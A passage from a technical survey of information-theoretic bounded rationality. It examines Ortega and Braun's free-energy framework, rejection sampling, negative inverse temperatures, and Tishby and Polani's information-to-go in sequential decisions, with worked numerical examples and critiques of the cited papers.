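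This removes the regress from the agent, because the agent no longer decides how long to think. For the same reason, the theory cannot be used to judge whether the agent thought for the right length of time. As Ortega and colleagues acknowledge, one can construct an objective that makes any given policy optimal, so the observer's description is informative only if interrupted agents behave as the particular penalty (1/β) KL(P‖Q) predicts.

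They don't always. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, consider an agent that draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. If F(v) is the chance that one draw is at most v, the chance that the highest of m draws is at most v is F(v)^m. When the numbers are continuous, the probability density of ending up with v is therefore

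m F(v)^{m−1} × (density of v in a single draw)

This is an exponential policy with β = m − 1, provided that the utility of a ball is log F(v), which depends only on how the ball ranks among the others. If the best ball became a thousand times more valuable, the interrupted agent would choose exactly as before, while a free-energy agent with a fixed β would choose that ball much more often. Ortega and Braun also prove that the two kinds of policy get exponentially close as the number of draws and β increase together. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both policies quickly concentrate on the best option, and any two rules that do so will converge.

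The agent in these papers sometimes knows its costs. In the 2012 paper, it searches at random until its resources run out, but later in the same section it stops when further drawing no longer seems worth the effort. In the illustration, each draw costs 0.02 and the best sample size is 35. An agent that works out the number 35 has solved the kind of problem that the regress argument was meant to rule out. *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (Ortega, 2010) similarly describes an algorithm that inspects numbers until the best one so far, minus the cost of the divergence, reaches its peak. The agent escapes the regress only when something outside it ends the search, such as a deadline or, in Ortega and Braun's example of an antelope choosing which way to flee, a predator.

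### Decision complexity

Ortega and colleagues use a model of search to explain why the penalty should be a KL divergence, which the interruption story does not do. The agent draws points at random from a reference set B, which contains everything it might consider, until it hits a target set A inside B. If A makes up a fraction p of B, the expected number of draws is 1/p. Finding the prize takes a thousand draws on average, since the agent may open the same box twice.

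They then define decision complexity, C(A|B), as the cost of narrowing B down to A, and impose three requirements:

1. The cost depends only on the probability p = Pr(A|B), and does so continuously.
2. Costs add up. Narrowing a large set to a medium one and then to a small one costs the same as going straight to the small one.
3. The cost falls as the target becomes a larger share of the reference set.

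When the agent narrows in stages, the probabilities multiply and the costs add. If f is the function that turns a probability into a cost, then

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

Halving the target therefore always adds the same amount, f(½). A target of one in 1,024 is ten halvings away and costs ten times f(½). Narrowing to a fraction 1/√2 twice makes one halving, so each of those steps costs half of f(½). Repeating this argument fixes the cost of every fractional power of ½, and continuity fills the gaps. The result is

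C(A|B) = −(1/β) log p = (1/β) log E[N]

where N is the number of draws. The only freedom left is the constant 1/β, which sets the price of a nat. Finding the prize among a thousand boxes has a complexity of 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits, times that price.

### How reasonable are the three requirements?

Additivity is the most restrictive of the three requirements. The expected number of draws, 1/p, meets the other two but isn't additive. Finding a one-in-100 target takes 100 draws on average. An agent that first narrows the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of those, needs only 10 + 10 = 20 draws, but it must be able to restrict its later draws to the right tenth. In an unstructured collection it can't, because finding one member of that tenth doesn't reveal where the others are. Additivity therefore suits an agent that can search in stages, which the agent in the search model cannot do.

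The requirement that cost depends only on probability ignores how the options are organised. Suppose a reader wants to find a word in a 1,000-page dictionary and has no idea which page it is on. Because the words are in alphabetical order, she can halve the range with each page she opens, so she needs to open about ten. If someone shuffled the pages, she would need to open about 500 on average, even if she never looked at a page twice. In both cases each page has a probability of one in a thousand, so the decision complexity is about 10 bits. Her default policy cannot represent the difference, because it includes only where she expects the word to be and not how the pages are ordered.

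The dictionary also provides a counterexample to the rule that larger targets take less work to find. If 50 of the pages contain a misprint, those pages together make a target 50 times larger than the one page with her word. But to find one of them, she has to proofread about 20 pages, which is more work than glancing at ten to find her word.

One can relax additivity and still have a sensible theory. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, build deliberation out of small steps that reverse what economists call Pigou-Dalton transfers. Such a transfer moves wealth from a richer person to a poorer one, and its reverse moves probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. They require only that every such step increase the cost. Many functions satisfy this, including the sum of the squared probabilities,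 which involves no logarithm. The KL divergence is thus one of several reasonable measures, and the argument for choosing it depends on additivity.

### From complexity to free energy

To apply decision complexity to a choice among options, imagine that each option x owns a share Q(x) of the points in the reference set. Deliberation discards some of the points and keeps a fraction a(x) of those belonging to option x. If p is the fraction of all points that survives, option x's share of the survivors is

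P(x) = Q(x) a(x) / p

so p = a(x) Q(x)/P(x) for every option. Taking −(1/β) log of both sides and averaging over P gives the complexity of the whole deliberation:

C(P|Q) = Σ_x P(x) [−(1/β) log a(x)] + (1/β) KL(P‖Q)

The sum is the average cost of narrowing within each option. It would be the whole cost if the agent knew in advance which option it would choose. The KL term is the additional cost that arises because the agent doesn't know its choice in advance.

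Ortega and colleagues then define the utility of an option as a constant minus the complexity of narrowing within it, so U(x) = (1/β) log a(x) plus a constant. The total complexity is then a constant minus the free energy, E[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖Q), so the policy that minimises the total complexity also maximises the free energy.

This definition makes a substantial assumption, that an option one unit better than another keeps e^β times as large a share of its points. The three requirements don't imply that money or food affects anyone's search in this way. Applying the formula to payoffs given in advance therefore requires assuming that the agent discards points at exactly this rate.

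### Earlier versions of the axioms

In the earlier papers, the same logarithm measures reward instead. In *A conversion between utility and information*, Ortega and Braun (2009) require rewards to be real numbers, to rank events in the same order as their probabilities, and to add up. For example, the reward of having a coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given the coffee. The only function that meets these conditions is a positive constant times the logarithm of the probability.

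Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, derive the free energy from the equation U = (1/β) log P + constant, where the constant is arbitrary. An agent's initial behaviour Q corresponds to a utility of (1/β) log Q for each option. If a new utility U is added, the behaviour that matches the sum maximises E[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖Q). The utility implicit in the old behaviour therefore enters the cost of changing behaviour, (1/β) KL(P‖Q).

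The weak point is the premise that more probable events are more desirable. Ortega notes in his thesis that losing the lottery is much more likely than winning it, but nobody prefers to lose. He therefore restricts the axioms to systems that are free to choose their own events. Even for such a system, the premise implies that every habit and every mistake is a preference.

In the 2012 paper, Ortega and Braun apply the axioms to costs instead. Moving from one state of information to another has a cost, which could be in dollars, time or any other measure of effort. These costs are real numbers that add up, and less probable states cost more to reach. The axioms again lead to a logarithm, but now an action may be frequent because its cost is low, and utility is the change in costs caused by a new gain or loss. They motivate this approach with the work needed to compress a gas. The 2015 search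 model has the same structure, with random draws in place of the gas. The 2012 premise is easier to accept than the earlier one, because it allows an agent to do something often without wanting it.

### The value of a decision

With the default held fixed, the best policy is the exponential one derived earlier:

P(x) = Q(x) e^{βU(x)} / Z, where Z = Σ_x Q(x) e^{βU(x)}

In the repeated decisions of the previous section, the best default was the agent's own average behaviour. Here the agent starts with a default that it cannot adjust. Ortega and colleagues point out that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the default as the prior and e^{βU(x)} as the likelihood.

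Substituting this policy into the free energy gives

F = (1/β) log Z

Economists would call F the certainty-equivalent, the guaranteed payoff that is worth as much to the agent as the chance to make the decision. Suppose one option pays 1, another pays 0, and the default is fifty-fifty:

| β | Chance of choosing the better option | Certainty-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| → −∞ | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.14 |
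| −1 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.86 |
| → ∞ | 1 | 1 |

For any decision, as β → ∞, the certainty-equivalent approaches the highest available utility, which is the value for a perfectly rational agent. As β → 0, the agent follows its default, and the certainty-equivalent approaches the default's expected utility. As β → −∞, the certainty-equivalent approaches the lowest available utility.

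At β = 5 the agent almost always gets the better option, but the decision is worth only 0.86 after subtracting the penalty for processing information. As β increases further, the choice barely changes and the penalty shrinks.

Ortega and Lee found another way to read the formula. They prove that maximising the free energy is equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, and the adversary then subtracts a cost C(x) from each option, paying a penalty that grows exponentially with the costs it imposes. The adversary's best response is

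C(x) = (1/β) log [ P(x) / (β Q(x)) ]

which is higher for options that the agent has moved towards. At the optimum, these costs exactly cancel the differences in utility. In the two-option example the adversary charges the better option one unit more than the other, so the agent is indifferent between them. If the agent leaned further towards the better option, the extra charge would exceed its advantage. This explains why the best policy is random, although the adversary is only a mathematical device.

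### Negative inverse temperatures

An agent with no resources has β = 0 and follows its default, so a negative β does not represent an even greater shortage of resources. At β = −5, the agent in the table chooses the worse option more than 99% of the time, which takes it exactly as far from its default as choosing the better option equally often would.

A negative β makes sense when it describes something the agent doesn't control. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) add a reversed axiom for an opponent, who gives more probability to events that are worse for the agent. This makes the constant in front of the logarithm negative. An agent that assigns a negative β to its environment expects worse outcomes than its own probabilities suggest, and as β goes to negative infinity, it plans for the worst case. If β is positive, the agent is optimistic, and if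 β is 0, it trusts its probabilities.

For small β, the effect is an attitude to risk:

F ≈ E[U] + (β/2) Var[U]

so a negative β subtracts a penalty for variability. The 2011 paper has a minus sign in front of the variance term, which is a slip, since it would make cautious agents seek out variability. In the two-option example with β = −1, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, close to the exact 0.38.

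Ortega and colleagues use this to explain an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two boxes each hold 100 black and white balls. The participant knows that one holds 50 of each colour but doesn't know the proportions in the other. Most people bet on the known box when a black ball wins, and most of them stay with it when the winning colour changes to white. No single belief about the unknown box can explain both bets, because if it held fewer than 50 black balls, it would hold more than 50 white ones. Both bets make sense if the participant considers every mixture equally likely and applies a negative β to that uncertainty. With a prize worth 1 and β = −2, a bet on the unknown box is worth about 0.42, whichever colour wins, and a bet on the known box is worth 0.5.

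The sign of β can be interpreted only if the utilities are known independently. For any decision problem, Ortega and colleagues construct an equivalent one with a different β by stretching or flipping the utilities around the certainty-equivalent, which leaves the default, the choices and the value of the decision unchanged. An observer who sees someone choose a gamble three times out of four therefore can't tell whether that person is moderately good at choosing the option they prefer or equally good at avoiding it.

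### Choosing by random sampling

An agent could compute P(x) for every option and then choose at random, but it would have to evaluate every option first. Rejection sampling, a standard method in statistics, avoids this. The agent sets a target U* at least as high as the best utility, and then

1. draws an option x at random from its default;
2. evaluates it, and accepts it with probability e^{β(U(x) − U*)};
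3. returns to step 1 if it rejected the option.

The probability that a given round ends with the agent accepting x is Q(x) e^{βU(x)} / e^{βU*}. This is proportional to P(x), so the option it finally accepts follows the optimal policy exactly. Adding up over all options, each round succeeds with probability Z/e^{βU*}, so the expected number of draws is

E[N] = e^{βU*} / Z = e^{β(U* − F)}

The agent never has to calculate Z, the penalty or the policy. This answers the regress argument better than the interruption story does, because the agent reaches the best trade-off between utility and bits without solving a harder problem than the original one. The agent does have to know β and the target in advance. The sampler also doesn't describe an interrupted agent, because it stops only when it accepts an option and has no accepted option to act on if something interrupts it earlier.

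The target is hard to set in practice because the agent may not know the highest utility available. If the target is too high by Δ, the policy is still correct but the search takes e^{βΔ} times as long. If it is too low, the agent always accepts any option above it, and so does not distinguish the good from the best among those options.

Sampling has advantages over checking every option in order. Several processors can evaluate options at the same time, because accepting an option doesn't require comparing it with the others. Prior knowledge can also reduce the work. If the agent's default already puts all the probability on the best option, it evaluates only that one. Dividing the options more finely also needn't add work. If each option splits into sub-options that divide its default probability among them, and its utility is the certainty-equivalent of theirs, then Z and the expected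 number of draws stay the same, while an agent checking every option would have more to evaluate.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulation with one million policies. They took a million evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, squared them, and assigned the results to the policies at random as utilities. The default was uniform and the target was 1. They ran the sampler 300 times for each value of β in a range. The number of policies the agent inspected rose roughly in proportion to β, while average utility rose more and more slowly.

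By the formulas above, an agent with β = 10 inspects about 19 of the million policies and gets an average utility of 0.89, compared with 0.33 from the default. At β = 20, it inspects about 39 and gets 0.95. These figures would be almost the same with a billion policies if the same share were good.

However, an agent that inspected 19 policies and kept the best would get an average utility of 0.90, slightly more than the sampler. The agent's policy diverges further from the default, at 2.0 nats compared with 1.9. The sampler's policy gets the most utility possible for its divergence, but another method can sometimes get more utility with the same number of evaluations.

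### One good option in a thousand

The difference between divergence and evaluations is much larger in the case of the thousand boxes. Let the prize be worth 1 and the empty boxes 0, with a uniform default and β = ln 1000 ≈ 6.91. Then e^β = 1000, and

Z = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1000 = 1.999

The agent chooses the box with the prize with probability 0.001 × 1000 / 1.999, or about one half. Its divergence from the default is

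0.50 × ln(0.50/0.001) + 0.50 × ln(0.50/0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats

which is about 4 bits. At a price of 1/6.91 per nat, this costs 0.40. The expected utility is 0.50, so the free energy is 0.10.

With the target set at 1, each draw succeeds with probability 1.999/1000, and the agent needs about 500 draws on average. To be 99% sure of finishing, it has to allow for about 2,300 draws. Setting the target at 2 would raise the average to 500,000.

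A general identity connects the 4 bits with the 500 draws. The expected number of draws satisfies log E[N] = βU* − log Z. Since log Z is β times the free energy, it equals β E[U] − KL(P‖Q). Substituting,

log E[N] = KL(P‖Q) + β (U* − E[U])

Here the two terms on the right are 2.76 and 3.45 nats, which add up to 6.21, or ln 500. The divergence alone corresponds to e^{2.76} ≈ 16 draws. The other term depends on how far the agent's average utility falls short of its target, and for this agent the shortfall is one half.

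Agents with the same divergence can therefore need very different numbers of draws. If there were only 16 boxes, an agent with unlimited β would always find the prize. Its divergence would again be log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but it would need 16 draws on average instead of 500.

Changing β in the original problem separates the two measures further:

| β | Chance of finding the prize | Bits charged | Expected draws |
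|---|---|---|---|
| 2.30 | 1% | 0.02 | 10 |
| 4.61 | 9% | 0.47 | 91 |
| 6.91 | 50% | 3.99 | 500 |
| 9.21 | 91% | 8.62 | 909 |
| no limit | 100% | 9.97 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the agent evaluates ten boxes, but the free energy includes only one fiftieth of a bit for this. It includes only effort that changes what the agent does, and here the agent usually accepts an empty box, as it would have done without looking.

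In an example from Ortega's thesis, the number of bits tracks the number of evaluations, but this depends on the list of options being short. An agent looks for the largest of N = 10 shuffled numbers, inspects only some of them, and picks the largest it has seen. Across all possible numbers of inspections, the divergence from a uniform default was almost exactly proportional to the number of comparisons, with a correlation of 0.9991. With 1,000 numbers, inspecting 10 of them gives a divergence of about 2 bits, inspecting 100 gives about 5.3, and inspecting all 1,000 gives 10. Over most of that range, the bits grow with the logarithm of the number of inspections. Ortega notes that a full search takes a number of steps exponential in the number of bits it discovers.

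An agent that pays per evaluation also behaves differently from one that pays per bit. Suppose the agent with the thousand boxes paid a fixed amount for each draw. Each draw would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the prize, however many empty boxes the agent had already opened. If the price is below 0.001, the agent should therefore keep drawing until it finds the prize. If the price is above 0.001, it shouldn't start. The fifty-fifty policy that is optimal at 1/6.91 per nat is never the uniquely best policy for an agent that pays per draw.

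## Sequences of decisions and Tishby and Polani's information-to-go

In a series of decisions, each action affects both the agent's reward and the state from which it chooses next. A driver who takes a wrong turn loses time and then has to work out the route from a new place. An agent that can process only limited information therefore has to plan for the bits it will need later as well as for the rewards it will collect. This planning is easy if the agent keeps one default policy throughout, but it gets hard when the default is the agent's own average behaviour, because that average depends on which states the agent visits.

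### Planning with a fixed default

Suppose the agent has a default policy Q(a|s) and each action leads to a known next state s′. The free energy F(s) is then the expected total reward from s onward, minus 1/β times the expected total divergence, in nats, of the agent's policy from the default.

One can treat a whole path as a single option, which the agent picks from a default over paths. The KL divergence between two distributions over paths is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the states where those steps occur. The cost therefore splits up in the same way as the reward, and the agent can plan backwards from the end. If it already knows F(s′) for every state it could reach next, its choice in s is a single decision in which each action has utility R(s,a) + F(s′). The value of a single decision is its certainty-equivalent, (1/β) log Z, so

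F(s) = (1/β) log Σ_a Q(a|s) exp{β[R(s,a) + F(s′)]}

π(a|s) = Q(a|s) exp{β[R(s,a) + F(s′) − F(s)]}

The formula for F(s) becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy as β → ∞, and gives the value of following the default as β → 0.

Larsson, Braun and Tsiotras, in *Hierarchical State Abstractions for Decision-Making Problems with Computational Constraints*, use the version in which actions can have random outcomes. The utility of an action is the average of R + γF(s′) over the possible next states, where γ is the discount factor. To find F, the agent starts from any guess, applies the formula to every state and repeats. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the results after one pass differ by at most γd. All guesses therefore converge on the same solution when γ is below 1.

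### Two junctions

Suppose an agent has to turn left at one junction and then right at the next to reach its goal. Each turn takes one step and costs one unit of reward, and a wrong turn leaves the agent where it was. The default is fifty-fifty. At the last junction, the recursion gives

e^{βF} = ½ e^{−β} + ½ e^{−β} e^{βF}

where the first term is the correct turn and the second is the wrong one. The solution is e^{βF} = e^{−β}/(2 − e^{−β}), and the probability of the correct turn is

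1 − e^{−β}/2

The probability is the same at the earlier junction, because the last junction still lies ahead after either turn and lowers both turns' values equally.

| β | Correct turn | Bits per decision | Decisions per junction | Correct in a single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.697 | 0.11 | 1.44 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 0.816 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.932 | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.953 |

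The last column is for an agent that chooses once and receives one more unit of reward for the correct option. The agent at the junction is more accurate because it loses more than one unit when it makes a mistake. At β = 1, a wrong turn adds 1.23 steps on average, plus 0.26 units for the information needed to choose them, for a total loss of 1.49. A single choice between options that differ by 1.49 has a success rate of 0.816.

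Fifty-fifty is also the best default for this task, because the agent's turns over a whole trip are half left and half right.

### Trees with a different β at each step

Ortega and colleagues allow β to change from step to step. They start with one decision among complete paths and a single β. As the previous section described, an analyst can change β without changing the agent's choices by stretching the utilities around the certainty-equivalent. Ortega and colleagues do this to give the opening move the β they want, and separate the reward for that move from the utility of the rest of the path. Each opening move then leads to a smaller decision of the same kind, and they repeat the procedure there. The result is a tree in which s is the history so far, x is the next move, and

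F(s) = (1/β(s)) log Σ_x Q(x|s) exp{β(s)[R(x|s) + F(sx)]}

Either the agent or the environment can make the next move, and the environment's β again sets how pessimistic the agent is about the environment's moves. In backgammon, for example, β is positive for the player, negative for the opponent, and close to zero for the dice.

Since the stretching is reversible, any tree has an equivalent with any other set of nonzero βs. Ortega and colleagues note the strange consequence that a cautious player who plans for a hostile opponent is equivalent to a reckless one who deliberately chooses badly in the hope that the environment will compensate.

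The rejection sampling from the previous section also works for whole paths, so the agent doesn't need to compute F. If β is the same everywhere, the agent imagines a complete path by following its default, then accepts or rejects it as before. At the two junctions with β = 1 and a target of −2, the reward for a perfect trip, the agent accepts about one imagined trip in 2.7. If β differs between steps, the agent needs β(s)/β(sx) successful samples from the branch it is considering. For example, it needs two in a row if β is 2 now and 1 on the branch. The paper's text inverts this ratio, but its algorithm has it right.

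### Actions as code symbols

Tishby and Polani wanted a theory of the information in a whole course of behaviour, including the world's reactions to it. They start from an analogy between actions and codes. If every junction in a maze is replaced with a roundabout, the driver's only choice at each exit is whether to take it or drive on. Taking the third exit then requires three binary decisions, so any route can be written as a string of zeros and ones.

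These strings behave like codewords. In a deterministic maze, the starting point and the string together determine the destination. Joining a string that leads from A to B with one that leads from B to C gives a string from A to C. The length of the shortest string from one place to another measures how much an agent has to decide to get there.

When actions have uncertain results or the task has no end point, no single string describes the behaviour, so Tishby and Polani adjust the analogy by using the expected number of bits. They note that coding theorems generally apply to very long messages, while a trip through a maze may be short. They suggest imagining that the trip restarts forever, or that many decision processes share the agent's capacity, but they leave the proof that this gives tight bounds to later work.

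### Information-to-go

Information-to-go is the information that the agent and its environment together will process from now on. Suppose the agent is in state s and has just chosen action a. Its policy and the transition probabilities determine how likely every future sequence of states and actions is. Tishby and Polani compare this distribution with a much simpler prior, in which every future state and action is independent of the others. Information-to-go, J(s,a), is the KL divergence between the two:

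J(s,a) = E log [ p(s₁,a₁,s₂,a₂,… | s,a) / ( p̂(s₁) π̂(a₁) p̂(s₂) π̂(a₂) … ) ]

Here p̂ is the prior over states and π̂ the default policy. Separating the next step from the rest gives a recursion like the Bellman equation:

J(s,a) = E [ log P(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′) + log π(a′|s′)/π̂(a′) + J(s′,a′) ]

The first term comes from the environment's response and measures how much the action narrows down the next state, compared with the prior. The second comes from the agent's decision, and its average is the same divergence from the default as in earlier sections. Either term can be negative for a particular transition, though not on average. Tishby and Polani compare a negative term to a criminal case in which new evidence clears the only suspect and leaves everyone equally suspect.

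Three assumptions keep the calculation manageable:

- The prior over states is uniform at every step, so a dead end counts as much as a busy corridor.
- The policy stays the same over time, and the default is its average over that uniform prior.
- The agent has no memory and responds only to the current state.

Tishby and Polani expect the approach to extend to agents with memory. The prior ignores how states follow one another, so if an agent stands still in a deterministic world with |S| states, the environment term still adds log|S| at every step. Tiomkin and Tishby (2017), in *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value*, later removed this kind of contribution by counting only the information that the agent's next action carries about the new state beyond what the previous state and action already implied.

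### Joining Bellman and Blahut-Arimoto

Tishby and Polani minimise information-to-go minus β times value. Dividing by −β turns this into the objective used here, the value of an action minus the price of the information that follows it:

G(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − (1/β) J(s,a)

At the optimum, G, the policy and the default satisfy four equations together:

G(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) − (1/β) log P(s′|s,a)/p̂(s′) + (1/β) log Z(s′) ]

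Z(s) = Σ_a π̂(a) e^{βG(s,a)}

π(a|s) = π̂(a) e^{βG(s,a)} / Z(s)

π̂(a) = Σ_s p̂(s) π(a|s)

The equation for G is a Bellman equation with an added penalty for the information in the environment's response. The equations for the policy and the default are those of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, with G in place of the utility of a single decision. The algorithm cycles through all four equations until their solutions are consistent, so it updates the action values, the policy and the default in the same loop.

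### The maze experiment

Tishby and Polani tested the algorithm on a small maze, with the start in the lower left corner and the target in the upper right. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the target, and every later step gives 0.

Tishby and Polani plotted the best value against information-to-go and got a curve of the same kind as in rate-distortion theory, with shorter routes at higher information. At small β the policy is almost a random walk, which takes a long time to reach the target. As β increases, the policy becomes more deterministic and the routes get shorter.

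The random walk is hard to reconcile with the definition of information-to-go. If moves are deterministic, the environment term adds log|S| nats to every step, so a long walk has a large information-to-go however little information the agent's decisions use. The two-junction example has three states including the goal, and adding log 3 to each step changes the probability of a correct turn from 1 − e^{−β}/2 to 1 − e^{−β}/6. Even as β approaches zero, the agent turns correctly 83% of the time. Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, likewise observe that the environment term keeps behaviour directed at the goal when information is very heavily penalized. Tishby and Polani describe the walk as requiring little information, which is true of the agent's decisions but not of the total.

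Even penalizing only the information used in decisions need not make an agent wander aimlessly. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) compares two kinds of default policy in a grid world at small β. With a fixed uniform default, the agent follows that default, whereas with an adaptive one it follows the best policy that ignores the state. In an open room with the target in the upper right corner, that would mean moving up and right at random.

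At very large β, the algorithm finds a shortest route, as ordinary planning does, but where there are several it picks the policy that uses the least information. In Archer and colleagues' experiments, for example, an agent at the centre of a five-by-five room is two steps along and two steps down from a goal in the corner. Its default policy chooses "along" half the time and "down" half the time. While both moves bring it closer, it can follow the default and use no information. Once it reaches a wall that leads to the goal, only one move is right, and each step takes 1 bit. The agent therefore tries to stay near the diagonal. If it is two steps from the goal in one direction and one in the other, it chooses the longer direction with probability 2/3. The whole trip then uses 1.42 bits, compared with 1.5 bits if it tossed a fair coin at every free choice.

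### Perfectly adapted environments

Tishby and Polani also ask which environment would suit a given agent best. They hold the rewards fixed and vary the transition probabilities to make the free energy of the next step as high as possible. The answer is another exponential formula:

P(s′|s,a) = p̂(s′) e^{βR(s,a,s′)} / Z(s,a)

Tishby and Polani call an environment with these probabilities perfectly adapted. For example, if two next states are equally likely under the prior and their rewards are 1 and 0, the state with reward 1 must come next with probability 0.731 at β = 1 and 0.953 at β = 3.

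In such an environment, all information about the future is valuable, because an outcome's probability reflects its reward. Predicting the future well and earning a high reward become the same task. The classic example is John Kelly's 1956 model of gambling, in which a gambler who reinvests her winnings can use information about the result directly to grow her wealth faster. In most environments, though, much of what an agent could predict doesn't affect its reward. For example, a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella gains nothing from predicting the shapes of the clouds.

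Perfect adaptation is a special case because the transition probabilities have to match both the rewards and one particular β. An environment perfectly adapted to one agent is usually not perfectly adapted to another with a different capacity. The formula also counts only the reward for the next step and ignores the value of the next state. In Tishby and Polani's maze, every move from a square other than the target has a reward of −1, so the formula reduces to P(s′|s,a) = p̂(s′). The perfectly adapted maze would move the agent to a random square whatever it did, so the agent could not steer toward the target.

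Tishby and Polani mention the hypothesis that evolution may align organisms' rewards with the information in their surroundings, and they leave the extent of this alignment to future research.

### Charging only the agent

Jonathan Rubin, Ohad Shamir and Naftali Tishby published a simpler theory in 2012. They penalize only control information, the divergence of the agent's policy from a default policy, and leave out the environment's response. Their default is fixed and usually gives all actions equal probability, so the recursion at the start of this section solves the problem. They also use learning theory to argue that the resulting random policies are robust when the agent only partly knows the transition probabilities.

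Leaving out the environment makes sense if the aim is to model the agent's limits. A ball in the air, for example, uses none of the thrower's capacity. Leaving out the environment also removes the log|S| term that made the information-to-go of random walks large.

A fixed default can overstate how much information an agent uses about its state. Archer and colleagues give the example of a goal that is always to the north or east. An agent that moves north or east at random uses no information about its state, but its divergence from a uniform default over four directions is 1 bit per step. If the default were the agent's own average behavior, the divergence would be zero. Larsson and colleagues let the default adapt, but they weight the states by fixed probabilities that don't depend on where the agent goes. Because an average default gives some probability to actions that are impossible in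 certain states, they also add a large penalty that rules out those actions in those states.

### When the default depends on the route

Ideally, the weights would be the frequencies with which the agent visits each state. But Bellman's method requires that the best actions from a state onward not depend on how the agent got there or what it does elsewhere, and a default based on visits breaks this requirement. If the agent starts turning left more often at one junction, the default shifts toward left, so turning left requires less information at every other junction, including those the agent has already passed. The agent can't work backwards from the goal, because the information each action requires depends on the whole policy.

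Fixed weights restore the recursion but can give the wrong default. Suppose there are three junctions in a row where the correct turns are left, left and right, and the rules are otherwise as before. At β = 1, the default that gives the highest free energy for the whole trip is 64% left. If the three junctions are weighted equally, the equations settle on 67%, because equal weights ignore the extra decisions at the last junction, where the agent makes more mistakes because right turns are less habitual. The difference in free energy is only about 0.005 here, but it means that updating the default with equal weights can make the agent worse off. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm for a single decision never makes the agent worse off, and the proof that it converges relies on this.

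The effect is larger at a fork in the road. Suppose an agent that turns left at the fork has to turn left again at the next junction, and one that turns right has to turn right again. Both routes take two steps. An agent that always turns left, or always turns right, needs no information. An agent that uses both routes has to process information at the next junction or sometimes turn the wrong way there.

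When the junctions are weighted by visits, there are therefore two best policies, with worse ones between them. The iteration converges to whichever one is closer to its starting default. If it starts at exactly fifty-fifty, it stays there, and a high-β agent processes one bit per trip in a task that needs none. With equal weights on the three junctions and a large β, the iteration always ends at fifty-fifty, because the equations count the information processed at a junction that the agent could have avoided.

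*Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) avoids the circularity by first fixing the long-run frequencies of the states, then considering only policies that produce those frequencies. With these weights fixed, the problem becomes a rate-distortion problem, in which the distortion of an action is its immediate cost plus the expected change in a function that measures how costly the future is from each state. The agent uses the best deterministic policy if the information budget is large enough for it, and otherwise uses the whole budget. The difficult step is now choosing the frequencies, which still requires comparing all the possibilities.

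### What is known about convergence

For a fixed default and a discount factor below 1, the iteration always converges to the one optimal policy. For an adaptive default, the Blahut-Arimoto steps converge if the state weights and action values stay fixed, because the agent then faces a single decision. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* shows that the error after M rounds shrinks at least in proportion to 1/M.

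Convergence is less settled for the combined iteration, in which the values also change. Tishby and Polani report that theirs converged to a single policy at every finite β. They believe convergence can be proved along the usual lines, though perhaps without guaranteeing a unique solution, and they leave the proof to a later paper. The year before, the abstract of Tishby's (2010) talk, *Ambiguity aversion and the role of information in decision making and planning*, had gone further, announcing a unique global optimum and convergence even though the problem isn't convex. It doesn't include the proof. Whichever version of the problem the abstract covers, uniqueness can't hold in general when the default depends on visits, since the fork has two best policies.

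Later work extends the method but does not fully close the gap. The 2019 paper confirmed in a grid world that value iteration with an adaptive default can converge. *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2017) generalises the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to a fixed number of steps, with a penalty on what the state reveals about each action beyond what recent actions already reveal. An agent that plans with these methods should therefore try several starting defaults and compare the results.

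### A geometry of goals

Archer and colleagues redefine the distance from a state to a goal as the expected number of steps plus 1/β times the information in the agent's decisions along the way. This sum is the free energy with its sign reversed. The information term leaves out the environment's response. The default is the agent's average behaviour over the states it passes through before reaching the goal, starting from a random position.

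When β is very large, only the steps matter, and distance behaves almost as it does on a map. It is never negative, it is zero only between a place and itself, and a detour never shortens a trip. But the distance from one place to another can differ from the distance back, as it does when one direction is uphill.

A trip and its return can require different amounts of information, even on level ground. In the five-by-five room, going from the centre to a corner takes 1.42 bits, but going from the corner to the centre takes 5.42. The walls stop the agent from overshooting a corner, but to stop in the centre it has to be accurate in both directions.

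Archer and colleagues computed the distances between all pairs of squares in an eleven-by-eleven grid room with moves in eight directions. They averaged the distances in the two directions for each pair and drew a map that matched these averages as closely as possible. At β = 100 the map is a flat grid. At β = 0.1 it looks like a net wrapped around a ball, with the four corners close together, although they are the furthest apart in steps. An agent that can use only a little information can still reach a corner by pushing roughly in the right direction, because bumping into a wall wastes only one step. If collisions had a heavy penalty, the corners would move apart.

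The corners also become useful stopping points. In a seven-by-seven grid at β = 0.07, an agent heading for a square near the middle can reduce its total cost by about 19% if it goes to a nearby corner first and then uses a separate policy for the rest of the trip. Archer and colleagues call a sequence of states an "infodesic" if the costs of the separate legs add up to the cost of the whole trip. An agent on such a route can treat the intermediate states as goals without increasing its total cost.

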